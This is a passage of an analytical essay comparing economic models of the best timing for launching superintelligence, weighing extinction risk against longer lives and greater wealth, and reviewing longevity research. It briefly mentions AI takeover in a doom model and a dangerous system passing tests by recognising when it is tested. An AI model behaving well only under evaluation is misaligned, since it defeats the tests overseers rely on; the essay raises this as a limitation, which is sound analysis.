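Discounting lowers the 97 percent figure the most. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth about 18. Because the longer life is worth less than twice the life people already have, the risk of death they should accept to get it is far below 97 percent. Discounting changes the launch date much less when safety is improving quickly, because the best plan without discounting is already to wait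 until the risk is fairly low.

When safety improves very slowly, discounting can make the best wait before launch extremely long. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 142 years. In the model, only about 3 percent of people now alive would still be alive at launch, so for the rest, waiting that long is the same as never launching.

The better life after launch would be, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, with discounting at 3 percent and the risk falling by 10 percent a year, it would still be best to wait until the risk had fallen to 34 percent, because another year of safety work would improve everyone's chance of getting it. If life after launch is only longer, an impatient person cares less about it and is happier to wait, but if it is also much better, they want it to start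 now.

Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of $x$ years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) is proportional to $x^{1-\gamma}$. He sets $\gamma$ at 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value length of life. Twice as many years are then worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would turn down a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. They would accept only if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least two and a half.

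That is a sensible attitude to coin tosses, but if it were the only change to the model, the 97 percent would fall only to about 93 percent. A life 35 times as long as an ordinary remaining life is still worth about 14 times as much, so only a very high risk would outweigh it. However, the studies behind the figure asked people about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether their preferences would follow the same pattern over 1,400 years.

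### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A steady rate of safety progress is not very plausible, though assuming one simplifies the algebra. Bostrom expects researchers to learn more from a finished AGI than from the weaker systems before it, because they can test the AGI itself and use its abilities in safety work. Researchers would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow down.

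*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a schedule that starts once AGI already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the paper puts the best pause at 1.3 years, which cuts the risk roughly in half and ends when the rate drops to 5 percent. If the risk starts at 80 percent or more, the best pause is 6.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 2 percent.

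If developers can also choose how fast to reach AGI, reaching it as soon as possible is often best in Bostrom's model. Suppose that AGI is five years away by default, that the risk is 50 percent now, and that safety work before AGI lowers it by only 5 percent a year. Developers could wait the five years, pause for 1.3 years once they have AGI, and launch at a risk of about 20 percent. If they could build AGI today, they could pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at about 26 percent. The second plan is better in the model because the extra six percentage points of risk do less harm than five more years of people dying. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry towards AGI, then slow down once they have it and before they use it fully.

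That last pause may be too short to rely on. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer can use its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, but he also says that any such lead is now "a small number of months", which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his middle cases. Developers who raced to AGI might well arrive at nearly the same time, and then none of them could stop for long without being overtaken. They would have given up five years of ordinary safety work by racing, and they wouldn't get much of the pause that was supposed to make up for it.

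Testing could help developers decide when to launch. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its chance of causing catastrophe. At the first test the average risk estimate is 40 percent. By the rules of probability, a pass should lower it to about 24 percent and a failure should raise it to about 64 percent.

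The effect of testing on the wait and the risk at launch depends on the schedule. In the schedule described above, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar schedule with faster progress in the middle years, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The second result is still an improvement, because the extra early launches happen in the worlds where the tests look good. Bostrom concludes that developers should commit to a rule for responding to evidence rather than to a launch date. The rule helps only if developers follow it even when the results are unwelcome, and only if the tests are reliable. A dangerous system could pass every test if it could recognise when it was being tested and behave well until the test ended.

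Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He notes that nobody controls the date of superintelligence and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the discussion that followed, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one, but he thinks it is worth working through because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

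Some readers have taken the paper as a policy argument anyway. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom wrote that it argues for accelerationism, "a position that, given the present circumstances, I find abhorrent". This reading is understandable, since the abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", and a slogan about moving swiftly sounds like advice. But in the same models, it is better to wait several years when the risk is high and safety is improving at a moderate rate, so they don't support launching as fast as possible in general.

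### What the 97 percent means

The 97 percent is the break-even risk for average life expectancy when the only alternative is never to launch. It isn't a recommendation to launch at that risk. If the risk were that high and falling by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's own timing formula would give a wait of more than 15 years.

An online critic of the paper found a disturbing implication in a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and the certain killing of 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each are equivalent in the simple model. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on, so the critic concluded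 that it must be monstrous too.

Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores how gains and losses fall on different people, which was one reason for building the later models. He also gave two reasons why the lottery might differ morally from launching. Killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

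The reply addresses the number, but the critic pointed out that the same objection applies to the later models at lower risks. When the basic timing model favors launching at a 19 percent risk, it values that gamble the same as killing about one person in five to benefit the rest. The distinction between killing people and letting a technology go ahead may help justify a bystander's decision not to interfere, but it does much less to justify the developer's decision to launch. The point about equality is stronger, because everyone shares the same fate in the gamble, and some people would find that less unjust than a lottery in which only some die. They would still have to care more about equality among the living than about whether humanity has any future.

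The model also leaves out most of the ways a launch could go wrong. Bostrom notes that the 97 percent is a probability of extinction, and that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody. On his assumptions, the tolerable chance of building such an AI could therefore be even higher, perhaps as high as 100 percent. But life under such an AI might be miserable. The quality weights in his formulas are always positive, so a long life never counts as worse than death, and centuries of servitude would still add to the expected benefit. Someone who thinks such an outcome is at all likely should accept less risk than the formulas give.

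### The 1,400 years and the death rate

Bostrom has said that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate his point. The figure has little effect on the timing model's results, although some readers suspected that it drives them and that a million years would have made immediate launch the best choice in nearly every case. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, raising the lifespan to a million years means that people should launch when the risk reaches 19.2 percent instead of 18.6, after 9.1 years instead of 9.4. Once the possible gain is very large, the best time to launch depends almost entirely on the chance of getting it.

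If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, they should wait much longer, until the risk fell to 6.4 percent, which would take about 19.5 years from the same starting point. A person who already has 40 years left has much less reason to gamble on getting 60. The argument therefore depends on superintelligence more or less stopping ageing, but hardly at all on how many centuries of life that would add.

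The death rate before launch is a more serious weakness. The basic model assumes that everyone now alive has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8 percent of the population. The model's average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes a short wait look much deadlier than it is.

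This matters because the best launch date depends on how the deaths from waiting a little longer compare with the safety gained. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, replacing $m_0$ in the formula with the present death rate lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. That threshold would rise over time, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is probably closer to two decades than to one. Other dangers, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, would make waiting more dangerous and move the best launch date back toward the present. The correction doesn't change the 97 percent figure, which depends only on the average number of years people have left.

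Even in the original model, people could wait well past the best launch date without losing much life expectancy. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting between 19 and 20 years instead of 9.4 would reduce their life expectancy by only about 10 percent and cut the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who cared mainly about their own survival but would give up a little of it for their descendants might choose to wait longer.

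### What waiting buys

The timing model's results depend on how much safer each year of waiting makes the launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured this. In his own model, a company divides its computers between serving customers, improving its AI and making it safer, while a regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay. Time alone doesn't improve safety in this model, so a company that paused its research and used all its computers to serve customers would be no better at safety after the pause.

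Gan takes his numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The danger from the final AI would be about 57 times the regulator's limit, so safety researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At his central estimate of their productivity, with every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months for development and safety work together. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can keep both the risk and the delay within the limits.

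Gan also separates two dangers that Bostrom's basic model combines into a single launch, the risk of creating a more powerful AI and the ongoing risk of having a powerful one in the world. A pause postpones the first danger while the second continues. This is a reason to keep a pause short if very capable systems are already in use, and to pause before building them if safety researchers can make enough progress without them. Pausing before building them is hard to reconcile with racing to AGI first.

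A person who isn't sure how fast safety will improve can use Bostrom's formula to compare launching too early with waiting too long. Suppose that the risk is 50 percent and that safety work cuts it by either 10 percent or 1 percent a year. If the true rate is 10 percent, launching at once loses about 210 years of life expectancy compared with waiting 9.4 years. If it is 1 percent, waiting 9.4 years loses about 88 years compared with launching at once. Waiting by mistake therefore loses fewer years here, and the model's exaggerated death rate overstates that loss. People who wait can also change their plans if they find that safety research is going badly, but they can't reverse a launch.

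The risk might not fall smoothly. Suppose it stays at 50 percent until a breakthrough removes it completely, and the breakthrough has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year. The average risk then follows the same curve as before, but people who can recognise the breakthrough should wait for it, however long it takes. Waiting gives them a life expectancy of about 1,140 years, compared with 910 for launching on the best fixed date. If they can't tell whether the breakthrough has happened, they should launch on that fixed date, when the average risk is 19 percent.

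## Why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes in economic models

Bostrom's models mostly count years of life and represent abundance only through a number he chose for how good those years would be. Economists can put income and length of life on the same scale because people often trade one for the other, as when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. The Stanford economist Charles Jones did this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). He asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, longer lives, or both.

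### How long to run a dangerous machine

In Jones's first model, a planner acting for everyone controls an AI that raises consumption per person by about 10 percent for each year it runs. Each year, there is also a 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone. The planner decides how many years to run it, and if people survive, they keep their new standard of living for good. Jones's 10 percent is generous, since American living standards have grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. He made up the 1 percent risk for illustration.

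The right choice depends on how much people gain from consuming more. If $c$ is consumption per person, Jones takes the value of living for a year, or its utility, to be

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\ \ (\gamma\neq 1),\qquad u(c)=\bar u+\ln c\ \ (\gamma=1).$$

Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant $\bar u$ makes being alive better than that. The curvature, $\gamma$, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value (diminishing marginal utility), as Bostrom's $\gamma$ did for extra years. If one person is twice as rich as another, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer one when $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3. When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility can never rise above $\bar u$, however much people consume, but there is no ceiling when $\gamma$ is 1 or less.

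American policymakers typically value a life at 10 million dollars, and Jones uses this figure to set $\bar u$. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, it comes to 250,000 dollars a year. He puts average annual consumption at about 40,000 dollars, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

The planner should keep the AI running for as long as another year of growth is worth more than another year of risk. With growth $g$ and yearly risk $\delta$, the time to stop is when

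$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from additional goods. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner should stop when this value reaches ten.

| Curvature | Years to run the AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total extinction risk |
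|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so the planner should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. With a curvature of 1, doubling the invented risk figure therefore changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to not using the AI.

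### Unlimited income or twice the lifespan

A small example with a curvature of 2 shows why even enormous wealth justifies so little risk. Utility is then $\bar u-1/c$. Let present consumption be 1, so that a little extra consumption is worth its own amount. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, then $\bar u-1=6$ and $\bar u=7$. A year of life has a utility of 6 today, and unlimited income could raise it to 7 at most. If the launch carries a one-off extinction risk $x$ and otherwise makes everyone infinitely rich, it is worth it only if

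$$(1-x)\cdot 7>6,\quad\text{so}\quad x<\tfrac{1}{7}\approx 14\%.$$

If the launch instead doubles life expectancy and leaves income unchanged, people get twice as many years, each with a utility of 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 50 percent.

| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Twice the income | 7.7% |
| Ten times the income | 13% |
| Unlimited income | 14% |
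| Twice the life expectancy | 50% |
| Unlimited income and twice the life expectancy | 57% |

For someone with 40 years left, unlimited wealth would be worth less than seven extra years at their present income. Extinction takes away years and medicine adds them, so the loss and the gain are both measured in years of life. Wealth can only make each year better, and that benefit soon levels off. As Jones (2025) put it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

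The 14 percent is a rough figure. In later work Jones put consumption per person at 56,000 dollars, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption and raises the limit to 18 percent. A curvature of 3 would lower the original 14 percent to about 8 percent, and a curvature of 1.5 would raise it to 25 percent. None of these changes affects the 50 percent for doubled life expectancy, but that figure assumes that later years are worth as much as earlier ones. With Bostrom's diminishing value for extra years, it would be 40 percent.

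### Faster growth and better medicine together

Jones's second model is closer to a real launch decision. The planner launches AI once or never, and all of the extinction risk comes at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10 percent or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

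| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The 7.1 percent limit is half the one in the small example because incomes here double every 35 years even without AI, so the launch adds less. By the same formula, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent at a curvature of 2. Adding growth of 10 percent a year would raise that by only three percentage points. On these assumptions, Amodei's hope of cures is a far better reason to accept risk than Musk's hope of abundance.

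With a curvature of 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that economists have mostly used values above 1.

Giving more weight to the future weakens the case for risking extinction to raise incomes but strengthens the case for risking it to lengthen lives. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the highest acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption alone fell from 7 to 3 percent at a curvature of 2, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit rose from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91 percent depends heavily on a fixed birth rate, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case without this effect or any discounting, Jones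 finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

This is consistent with the idea that people who care about future generations should be patient, because Jones's planner doesn't have the option of waiting for safety work to lower the risk. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

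### A limit far below one percent

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first circulated in 2025) reached a much more cautious result than Jones. It begins with four uncertain steps. AI that does every economically valuable task better than people may arrive. If it arrives, it may take over the most important decisions. If it takes over, its goals may be bad for people from the start. If they start out good, they may still go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct. In either of these last two cases, humanity dies out or permanently loses control. If each step has a probability of one half, the chance of doom is about 19 percent.

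Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, nobody can have the full abundance that explosive growth would bring while keeping people safely in charge. A society content with more modest growth could avoid this particular danger.

In their central case, the curvature is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and a successful takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. One sentence in the paper mistakenly has 0.0028 percent. The planner should accept certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. The two limits are nearly equivalent, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future. If the danger keeps rising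 with consumption, the planner should never accept it.

These limits are so low mainly because the model makes being alive so much more valuable than income. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and they give life at that minimum a utility of zero. Their results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, which would be realistic only if a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. The table shows how their limit for an immediate risk changes if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, and everything else stays the same.

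| Curvature | Value of a year of life in their model, in years of consumption | Their limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The recalculated limits still fall steeply as the curvature rises, so the general finding holds, but it no longer rules out nearly every risk. Growiec and Prettner's main calculations also leave out longer lives, and they acknowledge that an AI that reduced mortality would make the gamble more attractive. Their 0.28 percent is therefore an estimate of how much risk abundance justifies, not evidence against taking risks for the sake of cures.

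### Paying for safety with money

If life is worth so much more than goods, people should be willing to give up a lot of goods to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that if a life is valued at 10 million dollars, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. He also notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

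How much to spend also depends on how far the money reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, there is a 1 percent extinction risk over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little.

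None of these figures includes benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones gave a more modest figure in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May 2026, calling 100 billion dollars a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, "easy to justify". The weak point is again that nobody has measured how much safety the money would buy.

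Growiec and Prettner report even higher figures. They find that, even at a curvature of 1, people in a booming AI economy should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth the remaining eighth would be as large as the original whole within about seven years. In these models, people therefore lose little by spending money on safety, but they lose a lot from delay if it takes years of life. Someone who hopes for cures should want to spend heavily on safety before asking patients to wait, as long as the spending reduces the risk as much as waiting would.

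Growth itself may also make people safer. According to Jones, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may now be advanced enough to be in great danger but not yet rich enough to spend enough on avoiding it. Faster growth could shorten that period. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise says that accelerating technology "can hasten the arrival of safety". But this depends on people still being able to act on what they learn. Growiec and Prettner point out that if an AI with fixed goals is already in charge, the danger could keep growing with the economy and nobody could redirect the wealth towards safety.

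### Who gets the income, and whether they still work

Average income doesn't show who gains. In the small example, a person who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 29 percent for unlimited income, while someone who consumes ten times the average should accept only 1.4 percent. The poor therefore have much more reason to take the gamble than the billionaires who run AI companies, who have almost none. But the poor gain only if somebody shares the wealth with them. If half the population became infinitely rich and the other half got nothing, average income would be infinite, yet the highest risk worth taking would drop from 14 percent to under 8. Unequal access to medicine also lowers the acceptable risk, from 50 percent if everyone's lives doubled to 33 percent if only half the population's did. Jones told the San Francisco Fed in September 2025 that there ought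 to be a way to share such a large pie, but that doing so was "a political economy question, not an economics question".

The wealth may also come more slowly than a growth rate of 10 or 30 percent implies. Jones compares an economy to a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so he estimates that even infinite software would make the country only 2 percent richer. He adds that weak links can bring harm sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

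Neither Jones's model nor Growiec and Prettner's includes free time. In both, someone who works sixty hours a week is as well off as someone who never works, if they consume the same amount. This could make the models' estimates of the value of abundance too low, because the ceiling of 7 in the small example is a limit on how much goods can benefit people, and more leisure might raise it. If freedom from work made every year of life a tenth better, it would justify a risk of about 9 percent by itself. It would have to make every year twice as good to justify as much risk as a doubled lifespan.

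Freedom from work might make life worse for some people. Jones told the San Francisco Fed that in economists' models "work is a bad, not a good", and wondered how he would find meaning once AI could invent better growth models than his. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of what makes a life good unspecified.

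The biggest doubt about the curvature is that the estimates come from people with ordinary incomes, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for people 55 times as rich. Growiec and Prettner tested values from 0.7 to 2, which they think covers the reasonable estimates, and they say most estimates are above 1. Past growth seems to have given people new goods as well as more of what they already had. An American in 1870, for example, couldn't have bought antibiotics at any price. But antibiotics were valuable chiefly because they kept people alive, so they support the case for better medicine more than the case for higher incomes.

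Someone who can't decide between two curvatures should weigh both rather than use the more likely one. In the small example, making everyone 55 times as rich would justify a risk of 40 percent at a curvature of 1 and 14 percent at a curvature of 2. A person who thinks the two equally likely, and who measures utility by what a little extra consumption is worth today, should accept up to about 29 percent. Even a modest chance that the curvature is low raises the risk that abundance can justify.

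Abundance alone is still a weak reason to accept extinction risk unless the curvature is close to 1. A developer who would take a 20 percent risk for abundance has to believe that ever greater wealth would keep making people's lives much better. Taking the same risk for longer lives doesn't require that belief, but superintelligence would have to give most people decades of life that ordinary medicine wouldn't give them in time.

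## Whether much longer lives need superintelligence

Medicine has lengthened lives for more than a century without superintelligence. The argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence would add far more years, and in time for people who are already old, and that nothing safer could keep them alive. Amodei has explained in the most detail why AI might work so quickly.

### What more intelligence would speed up

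In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI as a "virtual biologist" that would do a biologist's whole job, choosing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. He thinks many biologists are wrong to see AI as a tool for analysing whatever data slow laboratories produce.

He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one big discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which is how he arrives at his forecast of a "compressed" century. The same few scientists tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another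 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many copies of an AI could work on them at the same time.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some steps take time however clever the researcher is.

| Step | What more intelligence could improve | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
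| Finding new methods | Connecting known facts, trying many ideas at once | Discoveries that need an earlier discovery |
| Laboratory experiments | Choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed | Growing cells, which takes days or weeks |
| Animal studies | Replacing some of them with cell models or simulations | Months or more for each study |
| Human trials | Designing drugs with large, obvious effects | Years, or decades for long-term results |
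| Approval | Giving regulators clearer evidence | Bureaucracy |

He is fairly optimistic about trials. He argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Weaker drugs do need much larger trials. Suppose researchers test a drug on people aged about 70, of whom roughly 2 percent die each year, and give half of them a placebo. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year trial would need about 4,400 participants to show that the drug halved the death rate, and about 150,000 to show that it cut the rate by a tenth.

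In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei guessed that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo objected in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. However good a drug is, somebody has to find hospitals to run the trial and patients to join it. Amodei's best example of speed is the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. But those trials had two advantages that trials of a drug against ageing would lack. They took place in an emergency, and they gave quick answers because so many people were catching the disease.

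Slow trials don't by themselves weaken the case for launching superintelligence early. If cures always arrive ten years after superintelligence, launching a year later still delays them by a year. But governments could use that year to simplify the rules for trials and train more staff to run them. If this shortened the ten years by six months, patients would wait only six months longer. People can remove more of the delay before launch when more of it comes from trials.

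### Why curing diseases adds so few years

Amodei gave much less support for his forecast that people would live to 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he argued that doubling it again would be "on trend" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). He admitted in a note that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but said he was trusting the long-run trend.

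The trend is a poor guide because much of that increase came from saving children. A baby who survives measles may gain 70 years, while a woman of 85 who survives a heart attack may gain only a few. Once nearly all children survive, further gains have to come from the old living longer. S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist, and his colleagues studied the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. Life expectancy in the longest-living populations has risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reported that Olshansky expects fewer than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men to reach 100 in most countries.

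José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas reached a similar result by following people born in the same year. In rich countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived, on average, almost half a year longer than those born the year before. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* forecasts that this gain will shrink by 37 to 52 percent for later generations. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as the researchers expect, the gain would be only about a third of a year.

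Such forecasts have failed before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, just before better treatment of heart disease lowered them again. A forecast based on past medicine also can't rule out a completely new kind of treatment. Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks research on ageing could break it. His evidence therefore counts more against the trend argument than against the possibility of living to 150.

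Even a very long list of cures wouldn't be enough, though. Demographers estimate how many years a cure would add by recalculating everyone's chances of survival as if nobody died of that disease. Eliminating all cardiovascular disease would add only 2.87 years of life, according to *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases*. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* gives about 2.2 years for cancer. A Japanese calculation for 1995, in *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*, gave 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

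These numbers are small because an adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age. Curing it would lower a person's chance of dying by a quarter, to about what it was three years earlier. Three years after the cure, other diseases would have brought the chance back up to where it was. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky compared this to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, in which the moles come up faster the longer one plays.

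Curing everything at once would add more years than this, but still not enough. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) sorts 304 diseases and injuries by the age at which they do most harm. If medicine eliminated every disease whose burden keeps rising with age, including heart disease, dementia and type 2 diabetes, global life expectancy would rise by 17.4 years, to just over 90. People would gain 20.4 healthy years, so they would also spend less of their lives ill. The benefits grow more than proportionally as disease is reduced, because someone saved from a stroke lives to benefit from the treatment for dementia. By 2050, eliminating these diseases would bring nearly six times the health gain of reducing them by a quarter.

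That would be a great achievement, and Amodei's idea of attacking many diseases at once is well suited to it. But in Bostrom's simplest model, 17.4 extra years would justify a catastrophe risk of about 30 percent, compared with 97 percent for a life of 1,400 years. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best plan would be to wait about 20 years before launching. The argument for launching within a decade depends on superintelligence slowing or reversing ageing itself.

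### Slowing ageing and reversing it

A treatment that slowed ageing would make the chance of dying from every age-related disease rise more slowly. Suppose half of all 30-year-olds would normally live past 82. If their yearly chance of dying doubled every 16 years from age 30 instead of every eight, half of them would live past about 118. For half of them to live past 150 by curing diseases alone, doctors would have to prevent about 997 of every 1,000 deaths at each age.

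Slowing ageing would do much less for people who are already old. Half of today's 60-year-olds might live past 84, and the same treatment would raise that age to only about 94. To live much longer than that, they would need a treatment that made their bodies younger. This is a problem for the argument from urgency, because the people who have the least time to wait for superintelligence also need it to produce the treatment that is hardest to develop.

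Animal studies provide good evidence that the speed of ageing can change. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a type of worm. Researchers have also tried clearing out worn-out cells that cause inflammation, and resetting old cells to a younger state. But these worms live for only a few weeks, and a treatment that helps them may do little for humans, who already live for about 80 years.

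It would also be hard to prove that a treatment slowed ageing in people, even if the effect were enormous. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would lower a participant's chance of dying by only about 4 percent after one year and 20 percent after five. Amodei accepts that scientists could double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without knowing it yet. A drug that made old people biologically younger would show its effect much sooner, because their chance of dying would drop shortly after they took it. Even then, nobody could be sure that the effect would last until they were 150.

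Researchers want markers, such as chemical changes to DNA, that would show within months whether a body is ageing more slowly. A drug can improve a marker without lengthening anyone's life, though. AI may help find better markers, but researchers still have to check them against how long people live.

### What has reached patients by 2026

The most ambitious human trial so far tries to make cells young again. In 2012 Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Fully reverting a cell in a living person would be dangerous, because the cell loses its specialised function and may form a tumour. Partial reprogramming stops the process early, in the hope of making the cell younger while preserving its function.

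Life Biosciences, a Boston company, is testing this in people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Its treatment, ER-100, uses three of Yamanaka's genes and leaves out the one most strongly linked to cancer. Doctors inject it into the eye, and patients then take an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to switch the genes on. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June that the first participant had received the treatment.

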